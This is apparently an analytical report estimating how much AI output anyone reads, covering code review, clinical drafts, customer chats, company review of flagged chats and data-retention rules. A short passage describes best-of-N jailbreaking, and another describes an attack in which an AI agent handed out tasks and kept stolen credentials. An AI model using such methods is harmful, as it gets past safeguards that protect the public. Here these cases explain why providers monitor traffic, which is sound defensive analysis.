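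Individual reviewers seem to become more lenient with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents during seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell 22% between people's earliest reviews and their latest. The pull requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human code fell over the same months. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers looked less closely over time, but they had no measure of code quality, so the agents may just have improved.

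Other evidence suggests that reviewers put more work into AI code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people took 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. These results can all be true if people now look at more of the agents' pull requests, some pull requests need extra rounds of correction, and experienced reviewers write less each time.

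Whether code gets reviewed may depend as much on who submits it as on who wrote it. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that a person made with AI help received no review or comment from anyone else, but only 1.3% of those that an agent made alone closed without any response from the project's contributors. Perhaps colleagues assume that a person who submits AI code under their own name has already read it, but Claude Code users' habits suggest that this isn't a safe assumption.

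Some projects leave the review to another AI. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) compares 3,109 agent pull requests by who reviewed them. Projects merged 45% of those that only AI tools had reviewed and 68% of those that only people had reviewed. People may spend their time on changes they already want, so this gap doesn't show that the AI reviewers were stricter. The researchers also examined 98 unmerged, AI-reviewed pull requests. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the AI feedback was worth acting on.

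Private companies may read less of their AI output than open-source projects do. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he "barely" looks at raw code any more. Citing a post by the creator of Claude Code, they also describe Anthropic's software development as largely automated, with people stepping in only for exceptions. Neither account is a measurement, but both companies have the tools and the incentive to automate more than most.

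### Replies to patients and notes of visits

Doctors and nurses usually have to approve AI-written text before it is used. At some hospitals, a model drafts replies to patients' messages, and a clinician can edit the draft or write a new reply.

Clinicians don't use most of these drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, an early trial, 9,621 of the 12,844 replies had a draft. The average clinician used 20% of the drafts they had. In primary care, pharmacists used 44% and nurses 11%. The share of all drafts used was lower, at about 14%, because some of the busiest clinicians used few.

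In a Dutch trial reported in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages (58%), but only 227 of the replies they sent kept more than a tenth of the suggested wording. One draft included advice to send in a stool sample after the three weeks in which norovirus can linger. The clinician instead advised waiting four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high.

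Clinicians in the Dutch trial probably read at least some of the text in 58% to 100% of the drafts, since those who deleted nearly all of a draft had almost certainly looked at it, but those who opened a blank page may not have. The unread drafts did no harm because no patient received them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found the same pattern across live trials, where few clinicians used the drafts and nearly all drafts needed editing before anyone sent them.

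Clinicians use AI-written visit notes more. The software listens to a consultation and writes a note, which the clinician corrects and signs. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians edited 85% of 960 notes, so they presumably read at least part of each note they edited. They may also have read the other 15% and found nothing to fix.

The median note had 9% of its words changed, but individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects specialty, as ear, nose and throat doctors changed about four times as much as family doctors. The software supplier provided editing data for only 13% of the 7,545 notes in the study, so the 85% figure may not hold for the rest.

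Clinicians also focus on the parts of a note that matter most to them. According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they edit the assessment and plan most heavily, where the doctor records conclusions and next steps.

Reading a whole AI-written note takes little time. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median AI note was 168 words long, which takes about 42 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Doctors typically added 50 words and deleted none, which suggests that the notes' main fault was leaving things out.

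Omissions are hard to catch by reading, because the reader has to remember what the note doesn't mention. *For the record*, a review of research on such software, makes this point. It also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes produced by speech recognition. However, a reviewer can spot a misheard drug name more easily than a missing allergy.

### Sampling customer conversations

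Singla and colleagues give a chatbot's reply to a customer as an example of output that employees might review before use. Staff can do this when the AI drafts replies for them to send, but when a chatbot answers customers in seconds, people can only read the conversations afterwards. Any percentage for the share they sample would be a guess, because companies seldom share customer conversations with researchers and McKinsey's report has no separate figure for customer service.

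Suppose a shop's chatbot handles a million conversations a month, and five employees each read 100 a day for 20 days. They would read 10,000 conversations, or 1% of the month's total.

If a fraction *f* of conversations contain an error, a random sample of *n* conversations has a 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of including at least one of them. Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation to plan audits of whether AI researchers understand their own work. A 99% chance of finding a faulty case takes 90 random checks when 5% of cases are faulty, and 459 when 1% are. The shop's 10,000 readings are therefore plenty for finding a common error, provided the readers recognise it.

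Sampling is likely to miss rare errors. A mistake that affects one conversation in 100,000 would occur ten times a month, and the sample would have less than a 10% chance of including any of them. Sampling also finds errors only after customers have received the wrong answer. The shop can learn from a sample that its chatbot misquotes the returns policy, but nobody will have read 99% of the conversations in which it did so.

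### Outputs that software can check

Reading only a small share of AI output would matter less if software could reliably check the rest. The best example comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language called Lean. At five seconds a line, a person would need about 23,600 hours to read it, or nearly 12 years of full-time work.

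Nobody had to read the whole proof to establish that it was correct, because Lean's checking program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones under fixed logical rules. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Lean can't check whether a statement is really the Riemann hypothesis, so people still had to read the statement. It is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part of one half, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. They also had to read the definitions behind it, such as the definition of the zeta function, and confirm that the proof relied on no unusual assumptions. If the file had defined "zeta function" as something with no zeros, the statement would have been trivially true and Lean would have accepted it. But the statement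 and its definitions are a tiny part of 17 million lines, and mathematicians can compare them with textbooks.

Mathematicians still have reasons to read a proof that a computer has checked. They usually want to know why a theorem is true, which a check in Lean doesn't explain. A shorter version of the proof, with 76,000 lines, appeared five days after the first. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A determined mathematician could read this version in about 106 hours, at five seconds a line.

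This kind of checking needs an exact statement of what a correct output would be. Programmers sometimes have one, but more often they have tests, which cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Agents also write many of the tests, and people seem to review those least. Among projects that merge some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' pull requests concerning tests had no human review, compared with 25% of those that fixed bugs. Leaving tests unreviewed is risky for anyone who relies on them instead of reading the code.

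No such statement exists for a reply to a patient or a note of a visit. A program can confirm that the note has a section for allergies, but it can't prove that the note includes everything important the patient said. A second model could compare the note with a recording and would probably catch some omissions, but it might miss the same things as the model that wrote the note. Bodkin and colleagues, writing about research at the leading AI companies, argue that AI review can't replace human understanding unless someone proves that the review is adequate. A flaw missed in that research could end up in the next model. For a chatbot's answer about delivery times, an imperfect automated check may be good enough.

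## How much can staff at the AI companies read?

Even if neither the requester nor a colleague reads an output, someone at the company that supplied the model may. AI companies employ people to investigate misuse and judge the quality of answers, and some hire contractors to help. But the companies have recently given up access to the text for some business customers.

### From automated screening to a human reader

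Automated screening picks out many of the chats that reach a company's reviewers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes "classifiers", Claude models prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of misuse. Several can run at once while a conversation goes on as normal. When a classifier detects something, the system can flag the user's message and the answer to it. Software may deal with the flag by itself, for instance by blocking the answer, or a person may read the exchange and decide what to do.

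Even an accurate classifier would produce far too many flags for people to read. Suppose a service handles 2.5 billion exchanges a day, as ChatGPT did in mid-2025, and one in 100,000 is harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 22,500 harmful exchanges and 2.5 million harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged exchanges would be harmful. If a second automated check removed nine tenths of the false alarms and kept every harmful exchange, about 270,000 flags would remain, 8% of them for harmful exchanges. The rates are invented, but harmful exchanges are probably rare enough that companies need several layers of software before a person sees anything.

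Companies also sample conversations to train their models or check the quality of answers. Reviewers who rate these samples may read ordinary chats, such as a request for a recipe, that classifiers looking for misuse would not flag. When software labels the chats for research, as in the 2025 study of ChatGPT's use, no additional people read them.

### When staff may read consumer chats

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to monitor anything people submit to its consumer services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. OpenAI may also use chats to train its models unless the user opts out. Its suppliers, including firms that provide "support and safety services", may access personal data on OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI said in 2025 that if its software detects that a user is planning to harm somebody else, it passes the conversation to a small team of people,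 who can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police.

Some people outside OpenAI can also read ChatGPT conversations. Administrators of a business account can access the chats of employees who use it. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert about a serious safety concern, although an alert isn't the same as reading the chat.

OpenAI usually removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it, so staff have a limited time to read it. The company can keep the chat longer if the chat broke the rules or if the law requires it. If the user allowed training, the company can also keep a copy it has already separated from the user's account.

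Other companies had different rules about when people could read ordinary chats. In 2025 Google told users of its Gemini apps that human reviewers, some employed by contractors, read some chats to improve its services. Google kept the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deleted the originals. Meta's terms for its AI products allowed software and people to review conversations. Anthropic told consumers that by default its staff could not read their chats, except to enforce its rules or when users sent chats in as feedback.

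These policies set out when someone may read a chat, but not how many chats people read, so the company with the broadest permission isn't necessarily the one whose staff read the most.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Businesses can often get stricter terms than consumers, including zero data retention. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic withdrew that option for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps the prompts and outputs of such models for 30 days. Little changed for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept. Anthropic has since applied the rule to newer models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, according to its *Covered Models* list.

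By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when automated screening flags a conversation. The system logs every access, and the reviewers can't alter the log. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Flagged text can remain stored much longer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention agreement. These agreements have always had this exception, and they also exclude several products. For example, Anthropic stores requests for 29 days when a customer submits them in bulk to collect the answers later. Nobody is waiting at a screen for these outputs, so the stored copy may be the only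 chance for anyone to read them.

Reviewers may also work for a company other than the model's developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers who want to use the Fable models on Bedrock must agree to let AWS staff review their prompts and outputs, because Anthropic requires human review. AWS keeps the text for up to 30 days and doesn't pass it to Anthropic. AWS staff are therefore allowed to review any request to those models, but that doesn't mean they read many of them.

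Anthropic's argument for keeping the text is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its main example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. If each version has a 0.5% chance of getting past the model's safeguards, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92%. Software that keeps the requests can detect that they are nearly identical, whereas software that examines each one separately and then discards it would record 500 unrelated attempts, most of them unsuccessful.

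Stolen passwords and access keys pose a similar problem, because a thief's requests may look normal until someone compares them with the customer's usual activity. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report in which an operation against roughly 50 organisations used an AI agent that assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

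Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and might harm its commercial success, especially if competitors didn't do the same. Anthropic would have little reason to take that risk unless it believed the security argument.

Customers also had strong reasons to object. Richard Lutkus, a cybersecurity lawyer, points out that a firm may have set up zero retention so that it could use AI on privileged documents or medical records. In *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*, Lutkus (2026) accepts that limited access and a permanent log offer some protection, but argues that they aren't equivalent to storing nothing. A lawyer's duty of confidentiality applies even if a reviewer is very unlikely to open a particular document.

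Stored text can also reach readers whom neither the company nor the customer chose. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never had their data. The same article reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the new models.

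The security argument makes a convincing case for comparing requests over time, which requires somebody to store them, or at least some record of them. It gives less reason for the AI company to hold the text or for its employees to read it. Both companies have since designed systems that try to separate comparing requests from holding and reading the text.

### OpenAI's alert without the text

In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention to eligible API customers and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing.

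The customer's text stays on computers the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. If they find a worrying pattern, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category of activity and its severity. OpenAI's staff can use that to decide whether to act against the account, but they can't read the text unless the customer chooses to share it in an appeal.

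The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Either could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

They may also point to a security consultant testing a client's defences. A reviewer with the full text might tell the difference in a minute, perhaps because the consultant had pasted in the contract. With only a label for the type of activity, OpenAI's staff may have to ask the customer. Asking works well when an intruder is using the customer's account, since the customer also wants to catch them, but badly when the customer is responsible for the misuse.

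CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia as saying that zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer without reducing it. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information.

US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and the company keeps flagged images for manual review and reporting even when the customer has zero retention. This exception covers only images, so it doesn't let staff read a customer's text.

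Private Safety Processing is for businesses. Axios reports that people on ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans keep their existing data settings. Those plans never had zero retention.

### Leaving human review to the customer

Anthropic announced its own alternative on 1 September. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that lets a business keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and sends any flags directly to the customer.

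Anthropic still sees value in human review, because a person can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms. But many of the customers it consulted wanted their own employees to do it, since rules limit who may see legal documents or drug-safety reports. Anthropic had already advised companies that build on its API to set up their own human review of flagged prompts. The new system makes the customer's staff the main reviewers and requires no human review at Anthropic.

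Businesses have to opt in separately to customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review on Anthropic's side, so a customer that selects only customer-owned storage may still have Anthropic employees reviewing its flagged text. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention.

Anthropic opened the system to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, reports that the system creates a "Safety Case" when it detects a risk, and that the customer's security team then reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. According to Pogorelec, the Safety Case contains no prompts or answers, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the stored conversations.

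OpenAI introduced a wider set of business privacy features, called Private Intelligence, on 29 September, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). 凤凰网 reports that it has two parts, one of which is zero retention with Private Safety Processing. The other, Private Inference, went into testing with a small group of customers on 25 November. It keeps prompts and answers encrypted inside isolated hardware while the model runs, which is meant to stop OpenAI's staff from seeing the text during processing as well.

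| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who can read a flagged exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer ChatGPT or Claude | The AI company | The company's reviewers, and at OpenAI possibly its suppliers |
| Claude Fable, bought from Anthropic | Anthropic, normally for 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Claude Fable on Amazon Bedrock | AWS, for up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| OpenAI zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
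| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer |

Outsiders can't easily check these promises. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that a company's software must still decrypt a conversation to scan it, even if no employee can open it. When the article appeared in early September, neither company had published an independent audit or its exact flagging criteria. Anthropic had published a technical paper on its June rule but few details of the newer system. Lutkus identifies that paper as *Security and Privacy Design of Anthropic Retention and Review*. OpenAI planned to release a paper on Private Safety Processing that month.

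Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues that hardware and encryption can give better guarantees than a written policy. One method is remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what software a distant computer is running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining difficulties. Updates are difficult because a customer who has verified one version of the software can't assume that the next version will also keep employees out.

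### What enforcement counts leave out

AI companies publish some counts of what happens after a flag, such as accounts they ban, appeals they receive and reports they send to the authorities, but none of these counts shows how many outputs people read.

OpenAI sent 947 reports of suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of 2024. In the first half of 2025 it sent 75,027, or 79 times as many. Daily ChatGPT messages grew only about sixfold between June 2024 and June 2025, so most of the increase must have another cause. People may have uploaded more images, or OpenAI may have become better at detecting abuse material. The number of people reading chats could have stayed the same.

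Each report also covered fewer pieces of content on average. The 947 reports concerned 3,252 pieces, more than three each, while the 75,027 reports concerned 74,559, about one each. Many of those pieces may have been images that users uploaded, which aren't outputs.

The number of bans is also a poor measure of how many exchanges staff read, and could be higher or lower than that number. Software can ban thousands of spam accounts without anyone reading a chat, while a reviewer may read 200 exchanges before banning one suspected fraudster. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the count of bans doesn't reflect that reading at all.

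Appeals also make it harder to estimate how many chats people read, because an appeal against an automated ban may give a chat its first human reader, while an appeal against a reviewer's decision may only lead a second person to read the same text. A company would have to count the distinct exchanges its reviewers opened. Anthropic could presumably do this with its access log for the conversations the log covers.

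### How many reviewers would it take?

A reviewer who read one exchange a minute for eight hours, without a break, would read 480 a day. At that rate, OpenAI would have needed about 5.2 million reviewers working every day to read all 2.5 billion of ChatGPT's daily exchanges in mid-2025, or 7.3 million working five days a week.

If a company had 1,000 reviewers (an assumed number), they could read 480,000 exchanges a day, or about one in 5,200. The next table varies the volume and the time spent on each exchange. The 4.3 billion in the table is ChatGPT's extrapolated volume for late 2026.

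| Exchanges a day | Time on each | Reviewers needed to read them all | Share that 1,000 reviewers could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 billion | 15 seconds | 1.3 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| 2.5 billion | 1 minute | 5.2 million | 1 in 5,200 |
| 2.5 billion | 5 minutes | 26 million | 1 in 26,000 |
| 4.3 billion | 1 minute | 9.0 million | 1 in 9,000 |

A reviewer can read 240 words in a minute, which covers a short question and a fairly full answer. A flagged exchange probably takes longer, because the reviewer may need to read the earlier conversation to understand it. Agents' work takes much longer. The average Claude Code prompt leads to 2,400 words of output, so a reviewer who read all of it would get through only 48 prompts in an eight-hour day.

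Even ten times the assumed staff, or 10,000 reviewers, could read only about one exchange in 520, or 0.2% of the total. That is far smaller than the 13-percentage-point gap between the low and high estimates of the share of chat answers that users read at least in part. Company staff can therefore add very little to the overall share of chat answers that people read, though they may be the only readers of some outputs.

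Even if reviewers read only a small share of exchanges, those exchanges can come from many users. If 1,000 reviewers chose exchanges at random, someone who sent 3.6 messages a day, the mid-2025 average, would have a 22% chance of having at least one exchange read over a year. In practice, the chance would be higher for people whose chats set off the classifiers and lower for most others.

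## What fraction of outputs does anyone read?

A rough calculation suggests that people read at least part of 15% to 70% of the daily outputs from ChatGPT and the OpenAI and Google APIs, counting each model call as one output. The range is wide mainly because neither company publishes how many tokens an average API call uses. Counting generated tokens instead gives a lower share, roughly 10% to 40%.

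### A published estimate for one task

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the share of all AI outputs that go unread. The closest is a blog post, *dark tokens*, which breaks down the tokens a coding agent uses on a small bug fix. The user types 10 tokens and gets an answer of 200. The task also uses 2,000 tokens of standing instructions, 5,000 tokens of commands and their results, and 40,000 tokens of earlier text that the software resends. By this count, the user doesn't see 47,000 of the 47,210 tokens, or 99.6%.

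The post calls this ratio typical. Its main evidence is one real task in which the user typed a few hundred tokens and 26 model calls processed 5.8 million input tokens.

The 99.6% figure is based on all the tokens the customer pays for, most of which are repeated text. If repeated text is counted only once, the task has 7,210 tokens and the user sees 210 of them, so 97% are unseen. The agent's log also contains the commands and their results, which the post elsewhere classes as text that the user can inspect. If the user read the whole log, only the 2,000 tokens of instructions would remain unseen, or 28% of the total.

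These percentages count instructions and the results of commands, which are input to the model, so none of them is a share of outputs. The example shows how few of an agent's billed tokens its user sees, but it covers only one kind of work. An estimate for all AI services has to include the billions of chat answers that people look at.

### How long would it take to read everything?

Reading speed limits how much people can read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults read English non-fiction silently at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300.

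Google's 107 trillion tokens a day are about 80 trillion words. If everyone alive split the reading equally, each person would need about 41 minutes a day at 238 words a minute. At 175 words a minute it would take 56 minutes, and at 300 it would take 33.

If the 2.5 billion monthly users of Google's AI Overviews divided that text among themselves, each would have to read for two and a quarter hours a day to get through it all.

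But most of those tokens are input, and some probably represent images or sound. If 5% are generated text, the reading time falls to about 2 minutes a day per person if divided among everyone alive, or 7 minutes if divided among AI Overviews users. So people have time to read the text Google's models generate, though not everything the models process.

ChatGPT's users could easily read all the answers they get. In mid-2025 it gave about 2.5 billion answers a day to 700 million weekly users. If the average answer had 250 words, the average user would have needed less than 4 minutes a day to read all of theirs. The estimate of 4.3 billion messages a day for late 2026 assumes the same number of messages per user, so the reading time stays the same.

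The figure of 250 words per answer is an assumption, but public chat logs suggest it is about right. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* lists average answers of 215 tokens in LMSYS and 441 in WildChat, or about 160 and 330 words. Reading answers of those lengths would take the average user 2.4 or 5 minutes a day. Newer models may write more, but even 1,000-word answers would take only 15 minutes. A heavy user who gets 50 answers of 250 words a day would need nearly an hour.

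AI-written text may also be a little slower to read. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) compared 496 human-written articles with AI rewrites of them. A model trained on eye-tracking data predicted that the rewrites would take slightly more time per word but slightly less time overall, because they were shorter. This effect is too small to change the comparison much.

Reading the API output would take much more labour. OpenAI's and Google's APIs together process about 68 trillion tokens a day. If models generate 5% of those tokens, their output contains 2.6 trillion words, enough to keep 22 million people reading for eight hours a day. The companies that use these APIs may well have that many employees between them, so reading it all is physically possible. But they presumably pay for the output to save labour, and reading all of it would use up much of the saving.

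### Combining chat and API traffic

Having time to read an answer doesn't mean that anyone reads it, so an estimate also needs probabilities. For each type of traffic *i*, let *s<sub>i</sub>* be its share of all outputs and *p<sub>i</sub>* the probability that at least one person reads at least part of such an output. Then:

read share = Σ *s<sub>i</sub>* × *p<sub>i</sub>*

For example, suppose a quarter of outputs are chat answers, of which people read 90%, and the rest are API outputs, of which people read 5%. People then read 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 26%, of all outputs.

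The estimate below uses these two types of traffic and makes the following assumptions:

- ChatGPT handles 4.3 billion messages a day, each message leads to one model call, and somebody reads at least part of 90% of the answers.
- The two APIs process 68 trillion tokens a day, and somebody reads at least part of 5% of the outputs.

The 68 trillion combines Google's rate for October 2026 with the rate for March, when OpenAI last gave a figure.

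We can convert the API's tokens into a number of outputs by dividing by the average number of tokens per call, counting both input and output. The table shows the results for three possible averages.

| Tokens per API call | API calls a day | All calls a day, with ChatGPT | Calls whose output somebody reads | Read share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 34 billion | 38.3 billion | 5.6 billion | 15% |
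| 10,000 | 6.8 billion | 11.1 billion | 4.2 billion | 38% |
| 50,000 | 1.4 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.9 billion | 70% |

People read the same 3.9 billion ChatGPT answers in every row. The read share rises down the table because the same 68 trillion tokens are divided into fewer API calls, so there are fewer unread outputs. A company could therefore raise its read share per call by sending more old text with each request, without anyone reading more.

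On these assumptions, people read more than half of all outputs only if the average API call uses more than about 18,000 tokens.

### How many tokens does an API call use?

Some published measurements are above 18,000 and others are below it. For each kind of traffic, the table shows what share of outputs would be read if every call to the two APIs were as long as that traffic's average call.

| Traffic | Average tokens per call | Read share if all API calls were this long |
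|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B on OpenRouter, early 2025 | 920 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash on OpenRouter, early 2025 | 2,800 | 18% |
| All OpenRouter requests, late 2025 | 5,400 | 27% |
| Claude agents writing molecular simulations, 2026 | 19,000 | 52% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OpenRouter, early 2025 | 29,500 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash using outside tools, 2025 | 122,600 | 80% |
| Claude Opus coding agents at one company, 2026 | 480,000 | 87% |

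The same model can appear near both ends of the range. Gemini 2.0 Flash used about 2,800 tokens per request in ordinary OpenRouter traffic. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* reports that it used 44 times as many on tasks such as browsing websites and finding places on a map. We therefore can't tell much about how long a company's calls are from which models it sells.

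The simulation figure comes from *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (2026), which tested AI-written scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules. Two Claude models worked as agents on three prompts each. They made 43 to 60 calls per prompt, averaging 15,000 to 24,000 tokens per call.

Everyday coding agents seem to use longer calls. In the Claude logs that *TraceLab* (2026) analysed, calls with 32,000 to 128,000 tokens of earlier text were three times as common as calls with fewer than 32,000. In the table's extreme case, which *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* reports, 99.3% of the input in the Claude Opus period was text that the service had already stored from earlier calls.

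Agents use a large share of the tokens, but the average API call could still be short because short calls can make up most of the calls. Suppose half of the 68 trillion tokens went to calls of 50,000 tokens and the other half to calls of 2,000. There would be 0.7 billion long calls and 17 billion short ones, the average call would use about 3,800 tokens, and the read share would be 22%.

OpenRouter is probably the best guide to mixed traffic, because its average covers many customers and kinds of work. Its late-2025 average would put the read share near 27%. But that average is a year old and had been rising quickly, and OpenRouter's customers may differ from the large businesses that buy directly from Google and OpenAI. Overall, the OpenRouter data makes the lower half of the range somewhat more likely but can't rule out the upper half.

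### How often does a person read an API output?

The 5% for API outputs is also uncertain, because it averages over very different uses. Coding agents are one such use. *TraceLab* found that a coding agent takes an average of about eight steps to respond to one request, so a user who reads only the final message reads the output of about one call in eight, or 12.5%.

The fraction is lower for longer tasks. *TokTier* (2026) uses a public set of agent runs on programming tasks, with 761,000 requests across 26,100 runs, or about 29 requests per run. Someone who read only the final output of each run would read 3.4% of the outputs. For the molecular simulations, the figure would be about 2%.

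If nobody opens a task's result, the share of its outputs that anyone reads is zero. If half of all API calls came from such tasks and the other half from runs in which somebody read the output of one call in 50, the average would be 1%.

Software discards some outputs before anyone can read them. tianpan.co's *The Shadow Compute Tax* (2026) describes systems that guess a user's next question and generate the answer in advance. The user then often asks or does something else. If a shopping assistant prepares answers to three likely questions and the customer asks one of them, at least two of the three answers go unread.

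But many companies use an API to run a chatbot, and people presumably read its answers about as often as they read ChatGPT's. If a third of API calls came from chatbots whose users read 90% of the answers, people would read 30% of all API outputs even if nobody read any of the others.

The 5% may well be too low. On OpenRouter, roleplay with open-weight models used about a sixth of all tokens in late 2025. Roleplay requests are much shorter than coding requests, so they probably made up more than a sixth of the calls. If people read 90% of the roleplay replies, then people would read more than 15% of OpenRouter's outputs from roleplay alone. Google's and OpenAI's business customers probably do less roleplay, but they also run customer-service chatbots.

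A reasonable range for the probability that a person reads an API output is therefore 1% to 30%. For chat answers, eye-tracking evidence supports 85% to 98%. With 2,000 tokens per API call, the low ends of both ranges give an overall read share of 10%, and the high ends give 38%. With 50,000 tokens per call, the shares are 65% and 82%.

The next table varies one unknown at a time and keeps the others at their earlier values. Those values, including 10,000 tokens per API call, gave a read share of 38%.

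| Unknown | Values tried | Read share |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per API call | 2,000 to 50,000 | 15% to 70% |
| Chance that somebody reads an API output | 1% to 30% | 35% to 53% |
| ChatGPT messages a day | 2.9 billion to 6.4 billion | 30% to 46% |
| Calls per ChatGPT message, of which people see one | 2 to 1 | 27% to 38% |
| OpenAI's API tokens a minute | 30 billion to 15 billion | 33% to 38% |
| Chance that somebody reads a chat answer | 85% to 98% | 36% to 41% |

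The average number of tokens per API call affects the estimate far more than any other input. Better eye-tracking studies of chatbot users would barely narrow the estimate, since the full range of plausible values for how much of chat answers users read changes the result by only five percentage points. Google or OpenAI could remove most of the uncertainty by publishing its average number of tokens per API call.

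The number of unread outputs depends on how many times ChatGPT calls a model for each message. When it searches the web before answering, it may call a model several times and show the user only the last result. If every message led to two calls and only the second produced the answer, there would be 4.3 billion more unread outputs a day. OpenAI doesn't report the number of calls per message either.

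The estimate leaves out Google's search summaries, which could add billions of outputs. If each of the 2.5 billion AI Overviews users saw two summaries a day and people read at least part of 70% of them, the read share at 10,000 tokens per API call would rise from 38% to 48%. At 50,000 tokens per call, it would stay at about 70%, because it already matches the rate assumed for summaries. That assumed rate is the middle of the range for search, and two summaries a day is a guess.

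It also leaves out Claude, Microsoft's products, Chinese services and the Gemini app. Some of these mostly serve people in chat windows, while others do a lot of agent work, so including them could raise or lower the result.

### The share of generated tokens that people read

Counting each call as one output gives a one-word decision the same weight as a long report. In *TraceLab*, the median call generated 252 tokens with Claude and 184 with OpenAI's Codex. Codex also made many calls of about 40 tokens, often just to wait for an earlier command to finish or to stop it. Each of these counts as an unread output, although nobody needs to read it.

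Counting generated tokens avoids this problem. It also makes the length of the average API call irrelevant, but the result depends on what share of the API's tokens the models generated.

ChatGPT's 4.3 billion daily answers, at 250 words each, contain about 1.4 trillion tokens. If 5% of the APIs' 68 trillion daily tokens are output, the APIs generate another 3.4 trillion.

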